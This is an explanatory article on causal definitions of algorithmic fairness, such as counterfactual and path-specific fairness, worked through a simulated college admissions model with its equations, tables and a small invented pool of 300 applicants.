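# Causal Definitions of Fairness and Their Shortcomings in Simulated College Admissions

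## Causal models and the admissions decision

Causal definitions of fairness are mathematical criteria for judging whether a decision rule treats groups of people fairly. Researchers in machine learning and statistics have proposed them since about 2017, mostly for algorithms, such as those that help decide who gets a loan or a place at college. Many other fairness criteria use records of what happened. Causal definitions also use claims about what would have happened if a person had belonged to another group, or if the decision had gone the other way.

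College admissions is a common example. Suppose a college admits applicants by test score, and one group of applicants has lower scores on average because they went to worse schools and had less coaching for the test. The college treats equal scores equally, and the question is when such a rule is discriminatory. A defender of the college could say that low scores partly reflect weak preparation for college work, and that badly prepared students often leave without a degree. A critic could say that part of the gap comes from coaching, which doesn't make anyone readier for college, so the rule passes on a disadvantage the applicants didn't choose. Both are making causal claims about how group membership came to affect the score, and they need a way to write those claims down before they can take the argument further.

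### The diagram and the equations behind it

A causal diagram has one node for each variable and an arrow from each variable to whatever it directly affects. The arrows never loop back. Nilforoshan, Gaebler and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Conceptions of Fairness and their Consequences*, drew one for a hypothetical college. Its main chain runs from group to opportunity (schooling and access to test coaching), then to preparation (readiness for college), score, decision and graduation. The chain has side branches:

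| Variable | Direct causes | Can the committee see it? |
|---|---|---|
| Group (A) | none | yes |
| Opportunity (E) | group | no |
| Preparation (M) | opportunity | no |
| Score (T) | opportunity, preparation | yes |
| Decision (D) | group, score | yes, the committee makes it |
| Graduation (Y) | preparation, decision | only years later |

Opportunity affects the test score in two ways. Good schooling makes applicants better prepared, which raises their scores, and coaching can raise a score without improving preparation. The causal graph has no direct arrow from score to graduation. A high score can get an applicant admitted, but otherwise it is useful to the college only as evidence of preparation, which the committee can't observe.

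The diagram shows which variables affect which, but not by how much. A structural causal model specifies the size of these effects with an equation for every variable, which computes the variable from its direct causes plus a random term. The random terms are independent of one another and represent everything the diagram leaves out, like an unusually good teacher or a bad night before the exam. Drawing a set of random terms and running the equations in order, from group to graduation, produces one complete applicant. Repeating this many thousands of times produces an applicant pool.

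Kilbertus, Rojas-Carulla and colleagues (2017), in *Avoiding Discrimination through Causal Reasoning*, note that a set of structural equations produces exactly one joint distribution of the variables, but several sets of equations with different causal structures can usually produce the same distribution. Two analysts can therefore agree on all of the admissions office's data and still disagree about the model, so they need grounds other than the data to argue which variables affect which.

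### One applicant in two worlds

A structural causal model makes it possible to compute an answer to the question "what if this person had belonged to the other group?" In *Counterfactual Fairness*, Kusner, Loftus and colleagues (2017) set out the standard three-step procedure, which they take from the computer scientist Judea Pearl. The steps are usually called abduction, action and prediction. For example, the procedure can be applied to an applicant who scored 95 and belongs to the comparison group, which has more educational opportunities.

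Abduction means working backwards from this applicant's group and score, which are all the committee sees, to the applicant's random terms. A score of 95 is high, so the terms were probably favourable on the whole. Perhaps the applicant had more opportunity than most people in the group, got more out of the same schooling, or was lucky in the exam. The committee can't tell these explanations apart, so abduction gives a range of possible values, each with a probability.

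In the action step, the analyst replaces the equation for group with the value "target group", meaning the group with fewer opportunities. The other equations and the random terms already inferred stay the same, so the result is about the same person rather than a comparison with another applicant.

The prediction step reruns the model with the applicant's group changed. Opportunity is lower because the target group has less of it in this model. Lower opportunity reduces preparation, and both reduce the score. The college's rule then produces a decision for the new group and the new score.

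In a conference talk on their paper, Nilforoshan and colleagues illustrated the result with three comparison-group applicants who all scored 95. In the counterfactual world where they belonged to the target group, they scored 80, 85 and 90. The drops differ because people reach the same score through different mixtures of opportunity, preparation and luck, and in the model, how far a score falls when an applicant loses some opportunity depends on that mixture. Suppose the college admits everyone who scores above 88. All three applicants get in, but only one would have in the counterfactual world.

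This is a different exercise from changing the group label on the application and leaving the 95 alone. Changing the label tests whether the committee reacts to the label. The three-step counterfactual also takes in everything that followed from group membership before the person applied. (When the group is a race, it is disputed what changing it would even mean, and Nilforoshan and colleagues concede the difficulty.)

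### Policies, budgets and potential outcomes

A policy is a rule d(x) that gives each applicant with visible features x, here group and score, a probability of admission. If d(x) is 0.3 for some combination of group and score, the college admits about three in ten of the applicants with that combination. An ordinary cut-off sets the probability to 1 above some score and 0 below it, and a pure lottery gives everyone the same probability. Some of the fairness definitions allow few policies other than those with probabilities between 0 and 1, though such policies may seem odd for a college.

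The budget b is the largest share of applicants that the college can admit, so the average admission probability over the whole pool, E[d(X)], must be at most b. *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* (Corbett-Davies, Gaebler and colleagues, 2023), a longer work that builds on the 2022 paper, compares admissions with diabetes screening to show the budget's effect. A health service could in principle test everybody, so b equals 1, each patient can be considered separately, and people broadly agree on what a good policy would achieve. A college with b below 1 has to refuse one applicant to take another, and people disagree about whom to take because they weigh graduation against diversity differently.

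The college's decision can affect whether an applicant graduates, so each applicant has two potential outcomes. Y(1) is whether the applicant would graduate if admitted to this college, and Y(0) is whether the applicant would graduate if rejected. Y(0) is often 1, because rejected applicants go to other colleges and finish there. For a real applicant, the college learns at most one of the two, and it never learns Y(1) for someone it rejects. In a simulation, the analyst can compute both by running the graduation equation twice for the same applicant with the same random term, once with admission and once with rejection.

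To simplify, Nilforoshan and colleagues assume that every admitted applicant enrols and that admitting one applicant has no effect on whether another graduates. They acknowledge that the second assumption is questionable, because a diverse class might itself help students graduate.

### What simpler criteria miss

Long before anyone brought in counterfactuals there were criteria that a college could check against its own records or rules. Two of them come up constantly. Demographic parity means equal admission rates across groups, with no other condition:

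Pr(D = 1 | A = a₁) = Pr(D = 1 | A = a₀),

where a₁ is the target group and a₀ the comparison group. Blinding means withholding group membership from the decision, so that d(t, a₁) = d(t, a₀) for every score t. It has some legal weight in the United States. As Corbett-Davies and colleagues note, the Supreme Court's 2023 ruling in *SFFA v. Harvard* bars colleges from explicitly considering race, though they may still consider what an applicant writes about how race affected their life.

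When one group has lower scores, a cut-off that ignores group membership will normally admit a smaller share of that group, which violates demographic parity. To restore parity while still using a cut-off, the college has to consider group membership.

Each also allows decisions that most people would call unfair. Demographic parity only compares admission rates, so a college could satisfy it by admitting the best-prepared tenth of one group and a random tenth of the other. Blinding removes only the direct arrow from group to decision. The college with the cut-off of 88 was blind, but group membership would still have kept out two of the three applicants through its effect on their schooling and scores.

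Blinding can even make matters worse, as Kusner and colleagues show with an example from car insurance. An insurer can't observe how aggressively people drive, but aggressive drivers have more accidents and tend to prefer red cars. Members of one racial group also like red cars more than other people do, but they drive no worse. If the insurer bases prices on car colour and leaves race out, it overcharges that group. If it includes race, a linear model can remove the part of the colour preference that comes from race and use the rest to predict aggressive driving. The insurer therefore has to use race to keep it from affecting the price.

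Demographic parity is an "observational" criterion, meaning that it depends only on the joint distribution of recorded quantities such as features, group, prediction and outcome. Kilbertus and colleagues proved that no observational criterion can determine, in general, whether group membership influences a prediction by a route that nobody has accepted as legitimate. Their proof uses two scenarios from earlier work that look very different socially but produce identical distributions.

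The motivating case is graduate admissions at Berkeley, where women had a lower overall admission rate than men. Women had applied to more competitive departments, and after adjustment for department, their acceptance rate was slightly higher than men's. This may clear the university of discrimination if women simply preferred those subjects, but not if other departments had discouraged them from applying. The admissions table would look the same in both cases.

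Criteria that compare error rates between groups have a separate problem, because the decision changes the outcome used to score it. Suppose a college rejects an applicant who then never graduates anywhere. An error rate computed from the record counts this as a correct rejection, even if the applicant would have graduated had the college admitted them. Counting such cases as errors requires Y(1), which the record doesn't contain for rejected applicants.

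### Two families of causal definitions

Kusner and colleagues presented their 2017 paper as the first explicitly causal approach to fairness, and within a year Loftus, Russell and colleagues (2018), in *Causal Reasoning for Algorithmic Fairness*, were arguing that any approach that aims to be fair needs causal reasoning. Definitions multiplied, and it was not obvious how they related to one another. Nilforoshan and colleagues sorted them into two families in 2022:

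- Counterfactual fairness and path-specific fairness limit the effect of group membership on decisions, including effects that pass through schooling and scores.
- Counterfactual equalized odds, counterfactual predictive parity and principal fairness limit disparities between groups once potential outcomes are taken into account.

This split resembles a familiar legal distinction. Limiting the effect of group on decisions is close to disparate treatment law, which concerns treating people differently because of a protected trait. Limiting disparities is closer to disparate impact law, which concerns neutral-looking rules that burden one group more than others. Corbett-Davies and colleagues later extended the same classification to non-causal criteria, grouping blinding with counterfactual fairness and demographic parity with counterfactual equalized odds.

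Nilforoshan and colleagues won one of ten Outstanding Paper awards at the 2022 International Conference on Machine Learning, according to AIhub's *Congratulations to the #ICML2022 outstanding paper award winners* (2022). The award was for more than the sorting, since the paper's main results are about what happens to a college that adopts these definitions. Researchers have continued to build on the definitions. *Partial Identification Approach to Counterfactual Fairness Assessment* (2025) applies structural causal models to a recidivism score, and *Causal Evidentiary Governance for High-Risk Machine Learning Systems* (2026) turns path-specific fairness into a measure of harm that an analyst estimates by simulating interventions.

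The families differ in how much of the causal model they use. To check counterfactual equalized odds, a college needs to know the joint distribution of group, score and Y(1) in its applicant pool, but not how group came to affect schooling. To check counterfactual fairness, it needs the distribution of scores its applicants would have had in the other group, which requires assuming particular arrows and equations upstream of the score.

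## The simulated applicants and what the college wants

Nilforoshan and colleagues wrote the equations that produce the applicants' scores, whereas a real college would have to guess at them. Every counterfactual in the simulation therefore has a known answer, and bad estimates can't explain a fairness definition's poor results. The team published the equations and constants in 2022, and Corbett-Davies and colleagues reused them in 2023.

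### The equations

Each simulated applicant has a one-in-three chance of belonging to the target group. The other quantities follow in order:

- Opportunity: E = 1 − 1(target) + u_E
- Preparation: M = E + u_M
- Score: T = 50 + 4E + 4M + E×M + 7u_T
- Chance of graduating if admitted: logistic(M)
- Chance of graduating if rejected: logistic(M − ½)

Here 1(target) equals 1 for members of the target group and 0 for everyone else. The three u terms are random draws from a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The logistic function, 1/(1 + e^(−z)), turns any number z into a probability, so an admitted applicant with M = 0 has a 50% chance of graduating and one with M = 2 has an 88% chance.

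Group membership directly affects only opportunity in the simulation. Members of both groups turn opportunity into preparation at the same rate and have the same distribution of luck, and their test scores depend on opportunity and preparation in the same way. Every difference between the groups therefore starts with unequal opportunity, which makes the simulation about as favourable as possible to a critic of the college.

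For example, a comparison-group applicant who draws u_E = 0.5, u_M = −0.2 and u_T = 1 has an opportunity of 1.5, a preparation of 1.3, and a score of 50 + 6 + 5.2 + 1.95 + 7, or about 70. The applicant's chance of graduating is 79% if admitted and 69% if rejected. The simulation then draws one more random number between 0 and 1, and the applicant graduates if that number is no higher than the relevant chance. With a draw of 0.73, this applicant graduates if admitted but not if rejected.

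The same draw settles both potential outcomes, and admission always raises the chance, so no simulated applicant graduates only if rejected. Some would graduate either way, some would never graduate, and a fairly small number need this particular college. The equations imply these averages:

| | Comparison group | Target group |
|---|---|---|
| Mean opportunity | 1 | 0 |
| Mean preparation | 1 | 0 |
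| Mean score | 60 | 51 |
| Standard deviation of score | 13.3 | 11.5 |
| Would graduate if admitted | 67.5% | 50% |
| Would graduate if rejected | 59% | 41% |

The 2022 paper runs this model with 100,000 applicants and a budget of b = ½, meaning the college can admit half of them. The 2023 paper uses a million applicants and b = ¼. The larger pool only reduces sampling noise, but the smaller budget changes the college's options. At b = ½, the college could admit every target applicant and still have a third of its seats left, whereas at b = ¼ there are more target applicants than seats.

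### Where the nine-point gap comes from

The average score is 60 in the comparison group and 51 in the target group. In the comparison group, E and M both average 1, so the terms 4E and 4M add 8 points on average. The product E×M averages 2 rather than 1 because applicants with more opportunity also tend to be better prepared, so the total is 50 + 8 + 2 = 60. In the target group, E and M both average 0, but their product averages 1 rather than 0 for the same reason, so the total is 50 + 0 + 1 = 51.

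If target applicants had the comparison group's opportunities, their scores would rise by 9 points on average. Of these, 4 would come directly from opportunity, through test coaching, and 4 through better preparation. The last point comes from the product term and requires both changes together, because coaching raises scores more for well-prepared applicants in this model.

The split also depends slightly on the direction of the change. Comparison applicants' scores would fall by 5 points on average if they lost only the coaching advantage or only the preparation, but by 9 if they lost both, because the two losses overlap. In either direction, roughly half of the gap reflects readiness for college, so the college's defender and its critic are about equally right. The simulation doesn't show whether coaching raises real test scores by anything like this much.

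The product term also makes the effect of group membership differ between applicants. When a comparison applicant moves to the target group with the same random terms, the score falls by exactly 7 + E + M. The earlier applicant who scored 70 would fall by 9.8 points, to about 60. Another comparison applicant might reach the same 70 with less opportunity (0.5), less preparation (0.3) and a very lucky day, but would fall by only 7.8 points. Across the comparison group, the fall averages 9 points with a standard deviation of about 2.2.

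Without the product term, every applicant's score would fall by exactly 8. So all the variation in counterfactual scores, given what an applicant actually had, comes from that term, which has a coefficient of 1. This variation is crucial to what counterfactual fairness requires of a college.

### What the committee can learn from a score

The test score is a noisy measure of preparation. Luck on the day of the test, the 7u_T term, accounts for about 28% of the variance in scores for the comparison group and 37% for the target group.

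Among applicants who score 60, those in the target group are on average slightly less prepared than those in the comparison group. The best prediction of M is about 0.8 for a target applicant and 1.0 for a comparison applicant. This is because a 60 is a good score in the target group but an ordinary one in the comparison group, and an unusually good score is more likely to be partly due to luck. If luck played no part in the test, the target applicant would be the better prepared of the two, having reached the same score with less coaching.

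A college that cared only about graduation would therefore still use group membership, asking applicants from the target group for a slightly higher score. This awkward feature of the example means that a group-blind cut-off isn't quite the best policy even for that college.

### The college's utility

To say that one policy is better than another, the college needs a measure of what it wants. Nilforoshan and colleagues give each admitted applicant a value:

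u(x) = Pr(Y(1) = 1 | X = x) + λ × 1(target).

The first part is the chance that an applicant from this group with this score would graduate if admitted. The second is a bonus for admitting someone from the target group, and λ, which can't be negative, sets its size. In their conference talk, Nilforoshan and colleagues describe the goal as the number of bachelor's degrees plus λ times the number of target-group admits.

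For their 2022 calculations, they set λ to ¼, so four more target admits are worth as much as one more graduate. A target applicant with a 50% chance of graduating therefore ties with a comparison applicant with a 75% chance. With no fairness constraint, the best policy is to rank everyone by u(x) and admit from the top until the seats run out.

How much difference does a quarter make? The equations allow a rough calculation for the 2022 pool, with 50,000 seats:

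| | λ = 0 | λ = ¼ |
|---|---|---|
| Score cut-off, comparison group | about 55 | about 60 |
| Score cut-off, target group | about 58 | about 49 |
| Share of comparison group admitted | 62% | 47% |
| Share of target group admitted | 26% | 55% |
| Graduates among those admitted | about 39,300 | about 38,100 |

The number of target applicants admitted roughly doubles, from about 9,000 to about 18,000, while the number of graduates falls by around 3%. The drop is small because the applicants who gain or lose a place are near the cut-offs, where the chances of graduating are similar.

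Corbett-Davies and colleagues describe the college's aims a little differently. Their "academic index" is an applicant's estimated probability of graduating if admitted, given group and score. Its sum over the admitted class is the expected number of graduates, which is the same as the 2022 measure. They also drop the fixed exchange rate. A committee member may have any preferences over the total index and the number of target admits, as long as more of either is better. This includes someone who cares a great deal about reaching a certain level of diversity and much less about going beyond it, which no single λ could represent.

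### Graduates counted and graduations caused

The utility function uses Y(1) and ignores Y(0), so it counts all the graduates among the people the college admits, including those who would have earned a degree somewhere else. That suits a college that wants a class of future graduates, but it suits a government less well, since a government presumably wants more people to have degrees, wherever they earn them.

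In this model the two aims favour different applicants. The effect of admission on someone's chance of graduating is logistic(M) − logistic(M − ½):

| Preparation (M) | Chance if admitted | Chance if rejected | Gain from admission |
|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | 0.12 | 0.08 | 0.04 |
| 0.25 | 0.56 | 0.44 | 0.12 |
| 1 | 0.73 | 0.62 | 0.11 |
| 2 | 0.88 | 0.82 | 0.06 |

The gain from admission peaks at M = 0.25. The logistic curve is steepest at 0, and at M = 0.25 its two inputs, 0.25 and −0.25, are equally far from 0 on either side. The college prefers an applicant with M = 2 to one with M = 0.25 because the first is much more likely to graduate, but admission raises the second applicant's chance of graduating by about twice as much. A policy designed to cause the most graduations would therefore admit applicants with middling scores and reject the strongest, most of whom would graduate anyway.

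That sounds perverse for a college, and no one in this literature recommends it. The distinction still affects how many graduates the college appears to give up for diversity. Raising λ from 0 to ¼ in the 2022 pool reduces the number of graduates the college counts by about 1,200, but the number of graduations that admission causes stays at roughly 3,900. The comparison applicants who lose their places mostly graduate elsewhere, at nearly the rate they would have at this college, and the target applicants who replace them gain at least as much from admission. Over this range, then, the trade-off between graduation and diversity arises largely because the college counts only its own graduates.

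The calculation depends on the assumptions that other colleges have room for whoever this one rejects and that admission adds the same ½ inside the logistic function for everybody. Nilforoshan and colleagues made the second assumption for simplicity, not on the basis of an empirical finding.

Enouen, Sun and Liu (2023), in *Measuring, Interpreting, and Improving Fairness of Algorithms*, use the same admissions example but add a missing baseline, a world in which the college admits nobody. They compare each group's graduation rate under a policy with its rate in that world. In this simulation's baseline, 59% of the comparison group and 41% of the target group graduate, an 18-point gap that exists before the college makes any decision. Enouen and colleagues argue that a decision rule should be judged only on what its decisions cause, and they report that many policies on the Pareto frontier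 satisfy a criterion based on this baseline.

### The Pareto frontier in a pool of 300

People on an admissions committee will disagree about λ. Pareto dominance is a way of criticising a policy without settling that disagreement, and it is easiest to see with numbers small enough to check by hand. The pool below is invented for the purpose and comes from neither paper. It has 300 applicants and 150 seats, and scores are either high or low:

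| | High score | Low score | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparison group | 120 | 80 | 200 |
| Target group | 30 | 70 | 100 |
| Graduate if admitted | 80% | 40% | |

The proportions are based on the 2022 simulation. A third of applicants belong to the target group, and the college admits half of all applicants. If it admitted everyone, 64% of the comparison group and 52% of the target group would graduate, compared with 67.5% and 50% in the full model. One simplification is that applicants with the same score have the same chance of graduating, regardless of group.

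Suppose the college sets aside ten seats for low-scoring children of alumni, all of them in the comparison group. It fills the other 140 with the 30 high-scoring target applicants and 110 high-scoring comparison applicants. The class has 30 target students and an expected 24 + 88 + 4 = 116 graduates.

If the college instead gives five of the alumni seats to high-scoring comparison applicants and five to low-scoring target applicants, the class has 118 expected graduates and 35 target students. Every committee member prefers this new policy, from those who care only about graduation to those who care mostly about diversity. The alumni policy is strongly Pareto dominated because every member strictly prefers the same feasible alternative (one that stays within the budget). Ordinary Pareto dominance requires only that no member prefers the old policy and at least one strictly prefers the new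 one.

The Pareto frontier consists of the feasible policies that no alternative dominates. Here it starts with admitting all 150 high scorers. From there the college can admit more target students only by replacing high-scoring comparison applicants with low-scoring target ones, and each replacement costs 0.4 of an expected graduate:

| Target students admitted | Comparison students admitted | Expected graduates |
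|---|---|---|
| 30 | 120 | 120 |
| 55 | 95 | 110 |
| 80 | 70 | 100 |
| 100 | 50 | 92 |

Admitting fewer target applicants than the graduation-maximising policy does would reduce both graduations and diversity. The college has already admitted every high-scoring comparison applicant, so if it turned away a high-scoring target applicant, it would have to give the seat to a low scorer and lose 0.4 of a graduate. If that low scorer came from the comparison group, the college would lose some diversity too. The same is true in the full simulation, and Nilforoshan and colleagues leave these policies off the frontier.

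The point a member prefers on the frontier depends on λ. At λ = ¼, a low-scoring target applicant is worth 0.65 and a high-scoring comparison applicant 0.8, so the college stops at 30 target students. The order reverses above λ = 0.4, so at λ = ½ the college admits all 100. The choice is all or nothing because this example has only two score levels. The simulated college has applicants at every score, so it moves gradually along its frontier as λ rises.

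Nilforoshan and colleagues prove that every policy on the frontier is a group-specific cut-off policy, which admits everyone above some value of u(x) in each group and nobody below it. If a policy rejects one target applicant and admits another with a worse chance of graduating, swapping the two increases the expected number of graduates without changing the number of target students or the total admitted. The same is true of two comparison applicants. A policy on the frontier therefore has no such swaps left, so it must be a cut-off in each group. Applicants exactly at the cut-off can still face a lottery. In the small pool, the college would use one to pick 25 of the 70 low-scoring target applicants, whom it cannot tell apart.

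The proof also works for utility functions other than the one above, as long as the decision makers agree on which applicants would be worth admitting if there were room and rank applicants within each group in the same order. They can disagree to any extent about how to compare applicants across groups.

Agreement within groups is a weaker requirement than agreement on λ, but not everyone would meet it. Someone who wants to maximise the graduations that admission causes would not, because they would rank an applicant with M = 0.25 above one with M = 2. Nor would a committee member who values a fair procedure for its own sake, whatever class it produces. Showing that a policy is dominated gives neither of them a reason to reject it unless they accept that graduates and target admits are the right things to count. For a committee that does accept this, dominance is a serious objection, because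 no view about the relative value of the two goals can justify the policy.

Testing causal definitions on the small pool also requires knowing what each applicant would have scored with the other group's upbringing. Suppose that 30 of the 70 low-scoring target applicants would have scored high, that 60 of the 120 high-scoring comparison applicants would have scored low, and that nobody else's score would change. These numbers are consistent with each other, as a structural causal model requires. With the comparison group's upbringing, 60 of the 100 target applicants would score high, matching the comparison group's actual rate of 60%. With the target group's upbringing, 60 of the 200 comparison applicants would score high, matching the target group's actual rate of 30%.

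## Definitions that forbid group membership from affecting decisions

In the pool of 300, a college that cares only about graduation admits all 150 high scorers. With the other group's upbringing, 60 of the admitted comparison applicants would have been rejected, and 30 of the rejected target applicants would have been admitted. Group membership therefore affects the decisions for 90 of the 300 applicants, even though the admission rule doesn't use it. Counterfactual fairness counts all of this influence as unfair, while path-specific fairness counts only some of it.

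### Counterfactual fairness in two forms

Kusner and colleagues wrote their definition for a predictor Ŷ, such as a forecast of an applicant's grades. The predictor is counterfactually fair if, for every group a, every set of other features x and every alternative group a′,

Pr(Ŷ_a(U) = y | X = x, A = a) = Pr(Ŷ_a′(U) = y | X = x, A = a).

U stands for the random terms of the causal model. The left side gives the predictions for people with these features as they are, and the right side gives those for the same people after the three-step procedure has moved them to group a′.

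For their simulated college, Nilforoshan and colleagues use a version about decisions:

E[D(a′) | X] = E[D | X].

X is now group and score together, and D(a′) is the decision an applicant would have received in group a′. Among applicants who share a group and a score, the college must admit the same share as it would have admitted had they all belonged to the other group. Admitting every high scorer in the pool of 300 violates this requirement. The college admits 100% of high-scoring comparison applicants but would have admitted only 50% of them in the target group. It admits 0% of low-scoring target applicants but would have admitted 43% of them in the comparison group.

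The two formulas look almost the same but allow different inputs. Kusner and colleagues let the predictor use the random terms U. They prove that a predictor is fair if it uses only variables that group membership doesn't affect, and the random terms meet this condition by construction. A college could therefore estimate u_E and u_M for each applicant (roughly, how far the applicant's opportunity and preparation exceed the model's predictions) and admit the people with the highest values. The college has to infer these terms from the application, but the definition then holds them fixed when the group changes.

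The simulated committee can use only an applicant's group and score. If an applicant's group changes, so does the score, and the committee judges the new application from scratch. Suppose the committee tries to remove the advantage of belonging to the comparison group by setting a cut-off of 59 for that group and 50 for the target group, which admits about half of each. Comparison applicants who score 60 all get in, but by the simulation's equations, about a fifth of them would lose more than ten points in the target group and miss even the lower cut-off. The rule therefore fails, as does every other rule for this college except a lottery.

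Much of the difficulty arises because several random terms affect one score. Zhang, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *A Distribution Mapping Approach to Counterfactually Fair Reinforcement Learning*, study a health programme that chooses each week between automated calls and a live counsellor for patients who take opioid painkillers. They assume that each measurement has a single random term, and that a higher term always means a higher measurement. A patient whose first pain score is at the 70th percentile of one group would then be at the 70th percentile of any other group if they belonged to it, so a policy can use that rank and still be counterfactually fair. In the admissions model, opportunity, preparation and luck on the day each contribute a random term, so two applicants at the same percentile of one group can end up at different percentiles if they belonged to the other group.

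### The law-school experiment

Kusner and colleagues tried their definition on a survey of 21,790 students at 163 American law schools. The task was to predict first-year grades from race, sex, undergraduate grades and the law school entrance exam (the LSAT). They trained on 80% of the data and tested on the other 20%, comparing four predictors:

| Predictor | What it uses | Error (RMSE) |
|---|---|---|
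| Full | grades, LSAT, race and sex | 0.873 |
| Unaware | grades and LSAT | 0.894 |
| Fair Add | the parts of grades and LSAT that race and sex don't predict | 0.918 |
| Fair K | an inferred "knowledge" variable, independent of race and sex | 0.929 |

Root mean squared error (RMSE) measures the typical size of a prediction error. The fair predictors had an RMSE 5% to 6% higher than the full predictor's.

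The researchers thought race and sex affected every observed feature, so they couldn't take the simplest approach, which is to use only unaffected features. Fair K assumes that a student's knowledge influences both sets of grades and the LSAT score, and infers that knowledge from the student's record. Fair Add makes the stronger assumption that race and sex shift grades and scores by fixed amounts, which let it extract more information.

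They then checked the first two predictors for unfairness by generating students from the Fair K model with their race or sex changed. Changing race shifted the predictions of both, though less for the predictor that ignored race. Changing sex had little effect because the fitted model had only a weak link from sex to grades and LSAT scores.

The small loss of accuracy was encouraging, but it is weak evidence about admissions. The unfairness test assumed that one of the researchers' own causal models was correct. The students had all been admitted already, and nobody used the predictions to choose a class, so the experiment couldn't show how a fair rule would change who gets in or who graduates. The dataset remained a common test case, and other researchers have questioned the method. *Contrastive Fairness in Machine Learning* (2019) argues that the original evaluation may be inadequate under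 some conditions. *A New Paradigm for Counterfactual Reasoning in Fairness and Recourse* (2024) uses the same data to show that a different kind of counterfactual can favour different models.

### Forbidding some routes and allowing others

Counterfactual fairness does not distinguish between coaching that raises a score and schooling that makes someone readier for college. Nabi and Shpitser (2017), in *Fair Inference on Outcomes*, allow for this distinction by defining discrimination as an effect that travels along "disallowed" causal routes. Their example is a physical fitness test on which men and women perform differently. An employer may reasonably use it to hire construction workers but not accountants, so the route from sex to test result to job offer is discriminatory only in hiring accountants.

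In *Path-Specific Counterfactual Fairness*, Chiappa and Gillam (2018) apply the idea to the Berkeley admissions figures. They regard the effect of sex through choice of department as fair, so a fair rule should not remove it. Someone who thought the departments had discouraged women from applying would consider that effect unfair and forbid it.

In the notation of Nilforoshan and colleagues, a policy is path-specifically fair if

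E[D_{Π,A,a′} | W] = E[D | W],

where Π is the set of forbidden routes and W is the information that defines which applicants to compare. D_{Π,A,a′} is the decision after the applicant's group has changed to a′ along the forbidden routes and nowhere else. If Π contains every route and W is group and score, this is counterfactual fairness again.

The algorithm for finding that decision goes through the causal model twice with the same random terms. The first pass computes the actual value of every variable. The second pass starts from the new group and recomputes each variable in order, using the new value of a cause if the arrow from it is on a forbidden route and the old value otherwise.

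In the first pass, a target applicant with u_E = 0.5, u_M = 0.3 and u_T = −0.2 has an opportunity of 0.5, a preparation of 0.8 and a score of 50 + 2 + 3.2 + 0.4 − 1.4 = 54.2. If the only forbidden route runs from group to opportunity to score to decision (the coaching route in this model), the second pass raises opportunity to 1.5. Preparation stays at 0.8 because the arrow from opportunity to preparation isn't on the route. The new opportunity and old preparation give a score of 50 + 6 + 3.2 + 1.2 − 1.4 = 59.0. The direct arrow from group to decision isn't on the route either, so the committee sees a target applicant with a score of 59.0.

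The same applicant would do as follows under other choices of route:

| Routes along which group changes | Opportunity in the score equation | Preparation | Score | Group the committee sees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.5 | 0.8 | 54.2 | target |
| Coaching | 1.5 | 0.8 | 59.0 | target |
| Preparation | 0.5 | 1.8 | 58.7 | target |
| All | 1.5 | 1.8 | 64.5 | comparison |

The general formulas follow from the score equation, T = 50 + 4E + 4M + E×M + 7u_T. Raising E by 1 while M stays fixed adds 4 through the term 4E and M through the product E×M, so the coaching route adds 4 + M points to a target applicant's score. By the same reasoning, the preparation route adds 4 + E. Along all routes, E and M both rise by 1, and the score rises by 4 + 4 + (E + M + 1), or 9 + E + M. This is one point more than the two routes add separately, and the extra point comes from the product term.

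Lowering the cut-off for the target group to make up for the missing coaching doesn't satisfy this definition, because the committee sees the applicant as a member of the target group in both passes. With a target cut-off of 56, the applicant above is rejected with 54.2 and admitted with 59. With a cut-off of 50, this applicant gets in either way, but the college rejects someone with 48 who would have been admitted with a few more points from coaching. The same problem arises at any cut-off, because some applicants will score just below it.

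Methods for building path-specifically fair predictors also differ in how much information they discard. Nabi and Shpitser look for a "fair world", the probability distribution closest to the real one among those where the forbidden effect is zero or nearly zero. They predict from it by averaging over the variables that forbidden routes pass through. Chiappa and Gillam object that this loses information about the individual. They estimate the person's random terms, remove the unfair part of each affected variable, and keep the rest. For the target applicant above, with the comparison group as the baseline, their correction would replace 54.2 with 59.0. A committee that sees only the score doesn't know that M is 0.8, so it could only estimate the correction.

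### Direct, indirect and spurious effects

A related line of work takes a gap between groups and divides it up by cause. Junzhe Zhang and Elias Bareinboim proposed a three-part split in 2018, and Plečko and Bareinboim (2022), in *Causal Fairness Analysis*, built a general framework around it. Two of the parts come from older work on causal effects. For a move from the target group (a₁) to the comparison group (a₀), they are:

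- Direct effect: E[D(a₀, T(a₁))] − E[D(a₁)]
- Indirect effect: E[D(a₀)] − E[D(a₀, T(a₁))]

D(a₀, T(a₁)) is the decision for someone whom the committee treats as a comparison applicant but who has the score they would get in the target group. The direct effect is the change in the decision when only the group label changes. Nabi and Shpitser connect it to a 1996 US appeals court ruling, which asked whether an employer would have acted the same way if the employee had been of a different race and "everything else had been the same". The indirect effect is the further change in the decision caused by the change in score. Together they make up the total effect of group on admission.

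The third part, the spurious effect, comes from factors that precede group membership and, as *Fair Enough?* (2023) explains, produce differences between groups that membership did not cause. Nabi and Shpitser give an example with invented numbers where the group is people with a criminal conviction. Employers hire 6.0% of people with a conviction and 5.2% of people without one, so there seems to be no discrimination. But in this example nearly everyone with a conviction is a man, and employers strongly prefer men. If convictions had been assigned at random, employers would have hired 3.5% of people with a conviction and 12.5% of people without one. The conviction lowers the chance of being hired by 9 percentage points, but a spurious effect of about 10 points in the other direction offsets this.

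In the simulated college, with a budget of one half, a single score cut-off of about 56 fills the seats. It admits nearly 60% of the comparison group and 31% of the target group, a gap of about 28 points. When this gap is split into direct, indirect and spurious effects, all of it is indirect. The direct effect is zero because the rule ignores group, and the spurious effect is zero because nothing in the model comes before group.

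The indirect effect can be divided further by route. Giving target applicants only the comparison group's coaching would raise their admission rate from 31% to about 44%, and so would giving them only that group's better preparation. Giving them both would raise it to the comparison group's rate.

Splitting the gap in admission rates into direct and indirect effects is more revealing when a college uses group membership in its decisions. The policy that maximises utility at λ = ¼ admits 47% of the comparison group and 55% of the target group. This 8-point gap combines two larger, opposing effects. If the committee applied the comparison group's cut-off of about 60 to target applicants' existing scores, it would admit only 21% of them. The direct effect of moving from the target group to the comparison group is therefore a loss of 34 points, which a critic of affirmative action would cite,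 and the indirect effect is a gain of 26 points, which a critic of the schools would cite.

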